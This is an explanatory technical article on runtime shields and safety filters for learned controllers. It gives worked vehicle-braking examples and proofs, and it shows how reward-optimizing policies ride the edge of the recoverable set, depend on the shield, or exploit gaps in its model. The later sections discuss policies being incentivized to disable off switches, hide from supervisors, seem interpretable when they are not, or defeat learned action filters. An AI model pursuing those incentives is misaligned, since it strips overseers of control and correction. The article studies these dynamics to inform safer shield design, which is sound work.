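# How optimizing policies exploit or game a runtime shield

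## What a runtime shield guarantees against any policy

A runtime shield is a small, checked component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller may be a neural network, complicated planning software or a human pilot, and nobody has proved that its commands are safe. At every step, the shield works out where the command would lead, lets it through if a safe way out would remain, and otherwise substitutes another command. Engineers also call it a safety filter or a runtime assurance system. "Shield" is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

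One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, flies on the F-16 fighter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

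That manoeuvre did not depend on why the aircraft was diving. The same mechanism would have acted if the cause had been a software fault or a trained controller rewarded for flying low. Unlike an unconscious pilot, though, a trained controller is the product of a search for behaviour that earns reward. If the shield is running during training, it is part of the environment in which that search takes place. How far the search can get depends on what the shield guarantees.

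### The simplex architecture

A standard design for shields on physical systems is the simplex architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, credit to Sha and colleagues. It has three parts. The policy, here a learned and unverified controller, proposes actions. The fallback controller, which is simple and verified, takes over when the shield rejects a proposal; on a ground vehicle it may do nothing but brake. The decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the machine. Other authors call the policy the "advanced" or "primary" controller and the fallback the "baseline" or "backup" controller.

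At each control step, sensors report the state of the system, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The policy computes a proposed action from that state. The decision module predicts the state this action would lead to by the next check, and tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from there. If it could, the proposed action becomes the executed action, the one sent to the motor or the brakes. Otherwise, the shield executes the fallback controller's action. A step is an intervention if the shield makes the executed action differ from the proposed one. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with a new reading of the state.

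The attraction of the design lies in where it puts the burden of proof. Engineers certify the fallback controller and the decision module in advance, and, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts it, the plant remains under proper control "even if the advanced controller has bugs". Commercial aviation counts a failure as extremely improbable only at odds of about one in a billion. Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of neural network controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees about the networks themselves. With a shield in place, the safety proof gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when someone retrains the policy. (They add that a shield does not replace having some confidence in the controller behind it.)

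### Admissible and recoverable states

A state is admissible if it violates no safety constraint at that moment. A shield needs a stricter test. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing, so its state is admissible, but no driver could prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety*, a 2024 paper on applying control-theoretic safety to generative AI, describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as present actions that violate no constraint but still lead the system to a state where failure is unavoidable.

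The test that a shield needs concerns the future under the fallback controller. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the system is in state s and receives action a, write β(s) for the action that the fallback controller takes in s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set R as the largest set of states with two properties:

- no state in R is in U;
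- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well.

The fallback controller can start from any state in R and keep the system in R forever. The decision module must therefore reject the proposed action a and switch to the fallback controller whenever f(s, a) lies outside R.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller as well as the machine. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², but 66.7 m if the fallback brakes at 3 m/s². With the second fallback, states at that speed between 40 m and 66.7 m from a wall drop out of the set, even though the vehicle has the same brakes. In control theory, the viability kernel is the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe. For a car approaching a wall, full braking attains the kernel. For an aircraft or a walking robot, engineers usually can't attain it, so they use a smaller set that they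 can verify.

Engineers can determine the recoverable region in two ways. An explicit method computes the region offline and stores it, so the runtime check needs little computation, but the stored region tends to leave out many safe states. With an implicit method, the shield simulates the fallback controller from the predicted next state and accepts the action if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a known safe condition, such as a standstill or a holding pattern. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three backup-controller methods by the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable region limits what switching logic they can derive.

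*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) allows an approximate safety check to reject some safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one. Needless rejections reduce performance and, indirectly, safety. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Designers therefore have good reason to put the switching line as near the true edge of safety as they dare.

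### A vehicle and a wall

Take a vehicle that drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. It brakes at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the shield checks it every 0.1 s. The fallback controller brakes fully until the vehicle stands still. From speed v with braking b the stopping distance is v²/(2b), which here gives

20² / (2 × 5) = 400 / 10 = 40 m.

A state with distance d and speed v is therefore recoverable if d ≥ v²/10. (This counts a stop exactly at the wall as safe; a real design would add a buffer.)

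It would be a mistake to let the policy drive until the vehicle is 40 m away. The shield acts only at its checks, and between two checks the vehicle carries out whatever the module last approved. At 41 m the vehicle is still recoverable, but one more step of full acceleration leaves it 38.985 m from the wall at 20.3 m/s, when it would need 41.209 m to stop. The switching distance has to include that last step:

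- distance covered in the step: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2 + 0.015 = 2.015 m;
- speed at the end of the step: 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s;
- stopping distance from there: 20.3² / 10 = 41.209 m;
- total: 2.015 + 41.209 = 43.224 m.

So at 20 m/s the shield may approve full acceleration only if the wall is at least 43.22 m away. Other actions need less room:

| Proposed action | Distance covered in the step | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Room needed at 20 m/s |
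|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 2.015 m | 20.3 m/s | 41.209 m | 43.224 m |
| Hold speed | 2.000 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.000 m | 42.000 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.975 m | 19.5 m/s | 38.025 m | 40.000 m |

A decision module can use this arithmetic in two ways. It can ignore the proposed action, assume the worst one, and switch to the fallback controller whenever the vehicle is closer than 43.22 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, shrinking the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control period. Alternatively, the module can simulate the proposed action for one step and test the result, which lets a policy that holds its speed continue to 42 m. Simulation gives the policy more room but relies more on the model.

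Rules for self-driving cars use the same calculation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced a framework named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under this framework, the gap between two cars is safe if the rear car can accelerate as hard as possible for its whole response time, brake from then on, and still not hit the car in front, however hard that car brakes within a stated limit. With a standing car in place of the wall and a response time of 0.1 s, the smallest safe gap is again 43.22 m. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework's logic, explains that the calculation assumes maximum acceleration because the car's behaviour during the response time is arbitrary, and that is the worst case. At a safe distance, the rule permits any acceleration within the car's limits. Below that distance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023),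 a case study in verifying the framework, has the car carry out a fixed evasive response.

### Switching, projecting and masking

Shields handle unsafe proposals in different ways, which Krasowski and colleagues sort into action replacement, action projection and action masking. Suppose the vehicle is 42.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy proposes full acceleration. The proposal is unsafe because accelerating and then braking to a stop would take 43.22 m.

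A simplex shield switches to the fallback controller, and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². The executed action does not depend on the proposed one. This is the most common form of replacement, though a replacing shield may also choose randomly among the actions it has verified as safe.

Projection replaces the proposed action with the nearest safe one. With acceleration a, the vehicle needs 42 + 0.405a + 0.001a² metres, and setting that equal to 42.5 gives an acceleration of about 1.23 m/s². The vehicle still speeds up, but less than the policy proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe a widespread version, active set invariance filtering, which solves a small optimization problem at each step to find the smallest change that keeps the system within its safe set. The corrections are smoother than those of a switching shield, which can chatter (flip rapidly between the two controllers). Projection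 needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible measure for a discrete choice, such as between two lanes.

Masking limits the policy to safe actions before it chooses one. The shield computes that every acceleration from −5 to about +1.23 m/s² is safe, and the policy picks from that range, so it never proposes an unsafe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, calls this pre-shielding, and uses post-shielding for the case where the shield overwrites the action after the policy has chosen it. A pre-shield must compute the whole set of safe actions in advance, and in fast, complicated settings it may not have time. A fixed fallback controller may then be the only feasible choice.

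The choice of method does not affect safety, because under all of them the agent executes only actions that the shield has verified. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks with five learning algorithms, and found every combination safe. This result confirms that the implementations work as the theory predicts. It does not test what happens when the theory's assumptions fail, because the shield's model fits the simulated tasks.

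### The guarantee and its proof

A simplex shield guarantees that, under any policy, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states and so never becomes unsafe.

The proof is by induction on the steps. The system starts in R by assumption. Suppose that at step t it is in a state s in R, and the policy proposes action a. There are two cases.

1. The decision module accepts a. It does so only if f(s, a) is in R, so the next state is in R.
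2. The decision module rejects a and executes β(s). Since s is in R, the definition of the recoverable set puts f(s, β(s)) in R, so the next state is again in R.

Either way, the system is in R at step t + 1, so by induction it is in R at every step. Since no state in R is unsafe, the system is safe at every step. The vehicle is also safe between checks. Because it only moves towards the wall, it cannot have hit the wall during a step if it still has room to stop at the end of that step.

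The argument uses the policy only as the source of a and places no condition on a. It therefore holds whether a comes from a random number generator, a network with a trillion parameters, or a policy that was given the shield's source code and rewarded for crashing. The theorem covers every policy, including those nobody has trained yet, whereas a thousand test drives without a crash are evidence about one policy in a thousand situations. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety under a verified mechanism holds regardless of the chosen primary controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, where the policy is a learned controller for a delivery robot, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) state that safety holds regardless of how optimal the controller is.

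Versions of this proof appear throughout the field. Mehmood and colleagues split their theorem for groups of robots into the same two cases. Shielding papers often treat the environment as an opponent in a game and call the recoverable set the "winning region", meaning the states from which some choice of actions avoids harm whatever the environment does. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) is the most rigorous, using a theorem prover to produce machine-checked proofs that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Its model leaves the robot's control choices open within stated bounds, so one proof covers a family of controllers.

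The proof extends easily to real systems, where an action can lead to more than one next state. The module accepts an action only if every state that could follow, given wind, worn brakes or sensor error, is recoverable. If the vehicle's brakes may deliver anything from 4.5 to 5 m/s², the module must assume 4.5, which increases the switching distance from 43.22 m to 47.80 m. Some shields instead allow a small probability of harm, so their guarantees are correspondingly weaker.

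The theorem guarantees only that something bad never happens, so a vehicle that stops short of the wall and never moves again satisfies it. The theorem does not cover whether the policy does its job, how often the shield has to step in, or how the policy would behave without the shield.

### The four premises

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It assumes that the model includes everything the real system can do, that the shield decides correctly and on time, that the policy affects the world only through the actions the shield checks, and that the rule covers the harm that matters.

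f(s, a) describes the real machine only if the model covers the machine's behavior. Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it includes all the uncertainty relevant to safety. Such a model can be much simpler than the real dynamics, as long as it errs on the side of including too much. Mitsch and colleagues claim that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", but acknowledge that a formal proof cannot show whether the model is realistic. An abstraction gap is a difference between the shield's model and the real system that matters for safety. For example, a vehicle has an abstraction gap if its brakes are weaker than its shield assumes.

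The guarantee depends on the decision module deciding correctly and on time, a requirement that is easy to overlook because it is ordinary engineering. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a paper on recovering embedded controllers by restarting them, points out that the simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback controller and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. A fault in the underlying operating system is enough to void it. One missed check lets the vehicle accelerate for 0.2 s, which brings the distance it needs to stop to 46.50 m. The module also has to know the true state. Phan and colleagues assume that it does, and note that reconstructing a state from partial observations is error-prone. Hobbs and colleagues sum up the general worry as "who checks the checker?", and advocates of simplex reply that the switching logic should be simple enough for people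 to verify.

The guarantee assumes that the policy can affect the next state only through the executed action. This is easy to miss because it is implicit in the notation, where the next state is f(s, a) and the executed action a is the only input from the controllers. The assumption is reasonable for a small network that outputs a steering angle. It is less reasonable if the policy shares a computer with the decision module, can send messages over a network, or can influence the people who control the shield's off switch. The F-16 system has such a switch, and pilots trusted the system more because of it.

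Finally, the theorem protects only against U. Mitsch and colleagues show why the choice of U matters. One common rule for robots among moving obstacles, passive safety, forbids any collision while the robot itself is moving. A robot can satisfy this rule by stopping in the path of something that no longer has time to brake. They therefore also prove a stricter property, which requires the robot to leave others room to avoid it. Similarly, a shield whose rule mentions only the wall does not protect a pedestrian in front of the wall.

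If these premises hold, no policy can get past the shield, however capable it is, because the proof covers the worst possible proposal at every step. A policy that starts from a recoverable state can therefore cause the forbidden outcome only where a premise fails. Capability affects how likely the policy is to reach a state where one does. A faulty controller may hit an abstraction gap by accident and never do so again. But if the gap leads to reward, training will reinforce the behaviour that reaches it, even if nobody intended this and the policy has no concept of a shield.

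### Gaming, boundary riding and shield dependence

Gaming a shield means gaining reward, or reaching an outcome that the shield exists to prevent, by exploiting how the shield makes decisions. This can happen while the shield's guarantee holds, or because one of the guarantee's premises is false. Suppose that the vehicle's policy loses reward for each braking command it issues but not for braking by the fallback controller. It may learn to propose full acceleration all the way and leave the braking to the shield, but the vehicle still stops before the wall. Suppose instead that the decision module underestimates speed on a wet road, and that the policy learns to cross wet patches because the module lets it continue for longer there. If the vehicle then hits the wall, the shield has failed because its guarantee assumed that the module would not underestimate speed.

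Boundary riding is a weaker notion. A policy rides the boundary if it operates at or near the edge of the recoverable set because reward is higher there. For example, a delivery vehicle that earns more for arriving sooner will hold its speed for as long as the shield permits. It need not exploit how the shield decides, and every state it visits is recoverable. The theorem covers this behaviour as fully as it covers cautious driving, even though it may look reckless.

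Shield dependence is the loss of safe or successful behaviour when the shield is removed. A policy that has always had a fallback controller to brake for it may never have learned to brake. The vehicle then has a perfect safety record with the shield but hits the wall on its first run without it. Dependence, too, need not cause any failure while the shield operates, and the guarantee remains true because it covers only the policy and the shield together. One policy can show all three traits. The vehicle that leaves its braking to the fallback controller games the shield for reward, operates at the edge of the recoverable set, and would crash without the shield.

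## Why the best-rewarded policy works at the edge of the recoverable set

A policy can end up at the edge of the recoverable set without any information about shields. It only has to maximize reward under a safety limit when breaking that limit would earn more reward. The proof is simplest for limits on average harm, which much safe reinforcement learning research uses instead of a shield's absolute rule.

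### Limits on average harm

The usual model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action in some state and receives a reward r and a cost c, which measures harm such as a collision. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each later step count a little less. The agent should maximize its expected total reward, V_r, while keeping its expected total cost, V_c, at or below a threshold κ.

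Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a constrained problem "tempting" if some policy that breaks the limit earns more reward than any policy within it. A speed limit tempts a courier paid per parcel, but not a bus driver with a slow timetable. If a problem isn't tempting, the best permitted policy would still be the best without the limit.

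In a tempting problem, the best permitted policy has no slack: its expected cost is exactly κ. To see why, let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies:

V_r = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) and V_c = Σ d(s, a) c(s, a).

Mixing the frequencies of two policies therefore mixes their rewards and costs in the same proportion. Suppose that a safe policy has some slack and that a tempting policy exists. Before each trip, toss a biased coin and follow the tempting policy with probability

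α = (κ − V_c of the safe policy) / (V_c of the tempting policy − V_c of the safe policy).

The expected cost of this mixture is exactly κ, so it is within the limit. It also earns more reward than the safe policy because it sometimes follows a policy that earns more, so the safe policy was not the best one.

For example, suppose the limit is 5 collisions per 1,000 trips. A careful policy causes 2 and earns 10 per trip, while a reckless one causes 32 and earns 14. Driving recklessly on a fraction α = (5 − 2)/(32 − 2) = 0.1 of trips causes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 collisions per 1,000 trips and earns 10.4 per trip.

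The proof by Liu and colleagues requires a policy that can make one random choice at the start of an episode and stick to it. They add that in most environments an ordinary policy can land exactly on the threshold without that random choice. They also point out that the result is about averages, so it does little to constrain any single trip. In the example, nine trips in ten leave slack and the tenth uses it up.

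A policy with no slack is fragile. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who slightly falsifies the policy's sensor readings. If the false readings lead the best permitted policy to earn more than before, its new behaviour is tempting, meaning that it earns more than any permitted policy can, so it must break the limit. Someone monitoring only the reward would not notice the violation. Liu and colleagues also bound the harm that one false reading can do, and the bound rises with the probability of entering an unsafe state in a single step.

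### Limits that allow no harm at all

A shield with a hard rule permits no violations. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this as the limiting case in which the cost budget is zero. The no-slack result is trivially true in this case, because no policy can have a cost below zero and even a parked vehicle uses its whole budget. Showing that the best-rewarded policy works near the edge of a hard limit therefore requires a separate argument about its distance from that edge.

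If the best policy under a shield follows a trajectory that stays clear of the edge of the recoverable set, the shield would still accept any slightly different action. A small change to the policy therefore changes the reward by the same amount with or without the shield. Since no small change raises the reward with the shield, none raises it without the shield either, so the trajectory is also a local optimum of the unshielded problem.

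If some unshielded policy earns more reward than the best shielded one, the best shielded policy can stay away from the edge only if it is a local but not global optimum of the unshielded problem. For example, a vehicle might choose between a long road around a pedestrian square and a short one across it, and no series of small improvements turns the first route into the second. But when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how fast to drive or how late to brake, the best shielded policy will usually operate at the edge if the shield lowers the achievable reward.

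Oh and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the same conclusion, although they present it as good news about performance. They call a filter perfect if it intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the viability kernel. A policy that is optimal under a perfect filter and keeps that filter in deployment earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is because the filter passes every safe action unchanged, so training with it rules out no safe policy, including those that operate at the edge of the kernel. If reward is highest at the edge, successful training will lead there. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, which is the right choice for reward but lets the policy operate as close to failure as the physics allows.

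Their experiments with a simulated car include a task of each kind. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, and they observe that increasing the reward inevitably raises the chance of hitting the wall. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars, and the shortest path can often avoid every obstacle without any intervention, so optimizing for reward does little to push the policy toward the edge.

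Even when reward rises towards the edge, other effects can keep the best policy away from it. If wind or sensor noise can trigger an intervention, and interventions reduce reward, the policy should back off until another metre of distance would lose more reward than it saves by preventing interventions. Discounting can keep the policy back when the benefit of approaching the edge comes late. At γ = 0.95, a reward 200 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its undiscounted value, so training may never find it. (Discounting can instead push a policy towards the edge, by giving less weight to the reward later lost to hard braking.) Designers can also subtract reward for closeness to the edge, which is more effective than subtracting it only for interventions, as the vehicle example shows.

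### The fastest trip to the wall

The vehicle from the previous section now starts from rest, 240 m from the wall, and loses one point of reward each second until it stops at the wall. It still accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the shield still checks it every 0.1 s.

The fastest trip consists of full acceleration followed by full braking. Reaching a top speed v takes v²/6 metres and stopping from it takes v²/10 metres, so

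v²/6 + v²/10 = 240, which gives v = 30 m/s.

The vehicle accelerates for 10 s over 150 m and brakes for 6 s over the remaining 90 m.

A policy can achieve this by proposing full acceleration at every step. At 9.9 s, the vehicle is moving at 29.7 m/s and is 92.985 m from the wall. One more step of acceleration covers 2.985 m, and stopping from 30 m/s takes 90 m, so the vehicle needs exactly the 92.985 m available, and the shield approves the step. At 10 s, the shield rejects the next proposal, and the fallback controller brakes until the vehicle stops at the wall. The shield intervenes at 60 of the 160 checks.

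Another policy could follow the same path by proposing full braking itself from 10 s onwards. It would also finish in 16 s, without interventions, and earn the same reward. A penalty for interventions would favour the policy that brakes for itself, but it wouldn't move the vehicle further from the edge. The policy that relies on the fallback controller to brake must keep its shield at deployment. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes the same requirement for shielded training in general.

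(The distance of 240 m makes the switch fall exactly on a check. From most other distances, a policy that always proposes full acceleration gets its first rejection with up to 4.8 m to spare. A better policy would use up the spare metres by accelerating less hard in the last step, and the leftover room can also cause rapid switching between the controllers.)

A cautious policy that accelerates just as hard but brakes at only 3 m/s² reaches 26.8 m/s, starts to brake 120 m from the wall and finishes in 17.9 s. Throughout braking, it has two-thirds more distance than the fallback controller would need to stop.

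Neither policy breaks any rule, and if the shield's assumptions hold, both are equally safe. But suppose the brakes can deliver only 4.5 m/s² and the shield still assumes 5. The cautious policy never brakes harder than 3 m/s², so its trips are unchanged. The fast policy needs 30²/9 = 100 m to stop but has only 90 m, so it hits the wall at √(900 − 2 × 4.5 × 90) = 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h.

The fast policy also hands over to the fallback controller when the brake fault is most harmful. With the weaker brakes, stopping from speed v takes v²/90 metres more than the shield expects, which is about 1 m at 10 m/s but 10 m at 30 m/s. The policy hands over at its top speed, with no distance in reserve.

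A thousand cautious trips would not have revealed this fault. The shield's proof covers the faster policy too, but only if the proof's premises are true, and test drives are evidence for those premises only in the states they visit. A safety record from cautious policies therefore doesn't carry over to an optimized one, even with the same vehicle and shield.

### Fixed safety margins

Engineers could move the edge inwards by having the shield assume weaker brakes than they measured, so that it switches earlier. The policy would then optimize against the new edge, accelerating for as long as the shield permits and then braking at exactly the assumed rate. The table gives the fastest trip for several assumed braking rates, ignoring the small effect of checking only every 0.1 s.

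| Braking that the shield assumes | Top speed | Distance at which braking starts | Fastest trip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m/s² | 30.0 m/s | 90.0 m | 16.0 s | none |
| 4.5 m/s² | 29.4 m/s | 96.0 m | 16.3 s | 2% |
| 4.0 m/s² | 28.7 m/s | 102.9 m | 16.7 s | 5% |
| 3.0 m/s² | 26.8 m/s | 120.0 m | 17.9 s | 12% |

A margin lets the shield tolerate a specified error in exchange for a known delay. If the shield assumes braking of 4.5 m/s², brakes that weak do not cause a crash, and the trip takes 2% longer. The margin does not make the best-rewarded policy keep distance in reserve, as the cautious policy does. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at 9.8 m/s, slightly faster than it did with 4.5 m/s² brakes and no margin.

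The last row of the table shows the cautious policy's trip. Under a shield that assumes 3 m/s², no policy can brake later than the cautious one did, so the evidence from cautious driving does carry over, at least for the brakes. It therefore seems sensible to set the edge where the test record ends and accept the 12% penalty. The penalty depends heavily on the task, and with the same margin it would be almost zero on a long motorway trip with one stop at the end.

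When the filter is a neural network, it is harder to say what a margin covers. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a network to score actions for safety and let an action through only if its score exceeds a threshold. The right threshold would be zero if the score were perfect, but the learned score is approximate. They therefore raise the threshold, which shrinks the set of states the filter treats as safe, and report that this maintains safety despite errors in the score. But the threshold is in units of the score rather than metres or m/s², so an engineer cannot tell from it how weak the brakes may become.

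Designers also have reasons to keep margins thin. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive safe set can prevent good performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the filter itself, rewarding it for staying in the safe set and discouraging large corrections.

### What experiments show about trained policies

Experiments with shielded policies usually report reward and violations, and sometimes interventions. They seldom report how close the policy came to the edge of the recoverable set, so most of the evidence that policies work near that edge is indirect.

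Breaking a safety limit appears to increase reward on some tasks but not on others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares five methods on ten simulated control tasks. On one task, which involved steering around an awkwardly placed obstacle, a method that limits only the expected cost had a return of 34.2 and a safety probability of zero. The best return without violations was 22.9, from the paper's own shield. On another task, with a road and a speed limit, the expected-cost method again had a safety probability of zero, but its return was 22.9, slightly below the shield's 23.0. These returns come from trained policies, so they are only a rough guide to what the best policies could achieve.

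Goodall and Belardinelli also found that their policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, while the shield prevented every violation. This fits a policy that seeks reward beyond the recoverable set and relies on the shield to stop it. However, they trained the policy on simulated runs without the shield, so it had little chance to learn where the shield would act.

Intervention counts are a poor measure of boundary riding. In the same study, the shield of a simulated hopping robot intervened at every step, and the robot collected the full 1,000-point bonus for staying upright but nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the limits of the fallback controller and the small size of the set they could verify. Neither cause involves a policy seeking reward at the edge. Incompetent policies also trigger interventions. In *A Real-Time Control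 Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions in 30-second runs without the filter, depending on the traffic scenario, and none with it. A policy can also ride the boundary without triggering any interventions, as the vehicle that brakes for itself at the last moment does.

The best evidence that policies may learn to avoid triggering a shield, rather than push against it, comes from *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained four-legged robots to race each other to a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained without a safety filter and given one only afterwards repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and they played worse. Wu and colleagues report that policies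 trained with the filter learned tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

A policy can avoid overrides and still work close to the edge. Feints and abrupt stop-and-turn moves appeared noticeably earlier in training with the filter. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it came near danger. The safety results are mixed. In the symmetric game, the policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. The safest rivals, which received the filter only after training, stayed safe in 91.5% but won 44.6%. In an asymmetric version with an attacker and a defender, the policies trained with the filter were both the most successful and the safest, at 87.9%.

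Measuring boundary riding directly would require logging the remaining room at every check (d − v²/10 for the vehicle) and comparing its distribution before and after optimization. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Goodall and Belardinelli report such a measurement. For now, the claim that trained policies gather at the edge rests more on the argument from optimization than on measurement.

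## Which learning algorithms adapt to being overridden

Trained policies can be expected to operate near the edge of the recoverable set if training searches for the policy that earns the most reward under the shield, but not every learning algorithm does this. With the same vehicle, reward and shield, one algorithm can learn to get around the overrides while another keeps proposing actions that the shield rejects every time. The outcome depends on what each algorithm estimates or improves, and on whether that quantity includes the effect of an override.

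### Modified-action decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to cover overrides, and calls the result a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s, and the system executes the action the policy picks. The paper adds an action selection function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Simplex shields and masks both fit this model. A simplex shield's P_A moves the probability of every rejected action to the fallback controller's action, while a mask's P_A sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest.

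P_A depends on the whole policy, not only on the action it proposes in the current state. The model therefore also covers a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act, or who inspects a neural network's activations and lets the policy proceed only if satisfied. It also covers unwanted changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out the policy's actions.

### Four update rules

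Many algorithms learn an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward from executing action a in state s and continuing from there. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, which combines the reward r just received with an estimate for the next state, s'. The usual targets all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they lead to policies different from one another when the shield overrides actions.

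| Objective | Example | Update target | Accounts for later overrides? | Accounts for an override of the current action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | None; compares policies by total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s', a') over all actions a' | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s', a'), with a' drawn from the policy | No | No |
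| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s', a'), with a' the action executed next | Yes | No |

Q-learning computes its target as if the system will execute the best action in the next state. If a shield replaces that action and the result is bad, the estimate for the replacement falls and the estimate for the original action doesn't change. The target does not include P_A, so the solution is the optimal policy for the same system without a shield. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to this solution if training executes every action in every state infinitely often.

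Sarsa uses the next action actually taken instead of the best one. Under overrides, "the next action" could mean the one that the policy would choose or the one that the system executes, and Langlois and Everitt study both versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the policy's own choice and, like Q-learning, converges to the optimal policy for the unshielded system. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so its estimates correctly include future overrides. It then picks the action with the highest estimate as if the system were certain to execute it. (Sometimes no policy satisfies both of these requirements, and then nothing guarantees that Empirical Sarsa converges.)

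Evolution strategies use no such estimates. They vary the policy's parameters at random, run each variant, and shift towards the variants that collected more reward. Overrides change the total reward, so the search responds to them regardless of how they occur. Langlois and Everitt note that direct reward maximization is relatively rare, because ignoring the structure of the problem makes the search much harder.

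All of these differences concern training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a training process adapts when actions start to have different effects, whereas a policy with frozen parameters generally does not. If engineers add the shield only after training ends, none of these algorithms will have adapted to it.

### Two incentives

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a policy can avoid overrides that reduce its reward. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer towards states where the checks are weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Another example is the vehicle that learned to cross wet patches because its decision module let it continue for longer there. An algorithm has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that pass the check in the current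 step. Such a policy might avoid actions that trigger a constraint, or have a structure that looks interpretable to an overseer but isn't.

Reward maximization creates both incentives. Empirical Sarsa's objective creates only the state incentive, because it ignores the override of the current action, and the other two objectives create neither. Some of the behaviour called "adversarial" here is harmless. A vehicle that keeps its acceleration just below the shield's limit to avoid hard braking is responding to the policy incentive, just as one that fools the shield is. Langlois and Everitt also mention a less benign case from earlier work, in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned action filter.

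The 2021 paper derives the incentives from influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, later questioned this kind of analysis and listed the 2021 paper among its applications. They object that one diagram can fit several interpretations with different incentives. They would trust the analysis only if the rules governing everything other than the agent's decisions do not change in response to other parts of the model. Engineers who retune a shield after watching the policy would break this condition. Kenton and colleagues also redrew the diagram for modified actions, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the override before it decides. In their version, the agent's decision rule still depends on how the overrides work. The 2021 paper's convergence proofs and experiments do not use the diagrams.

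### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

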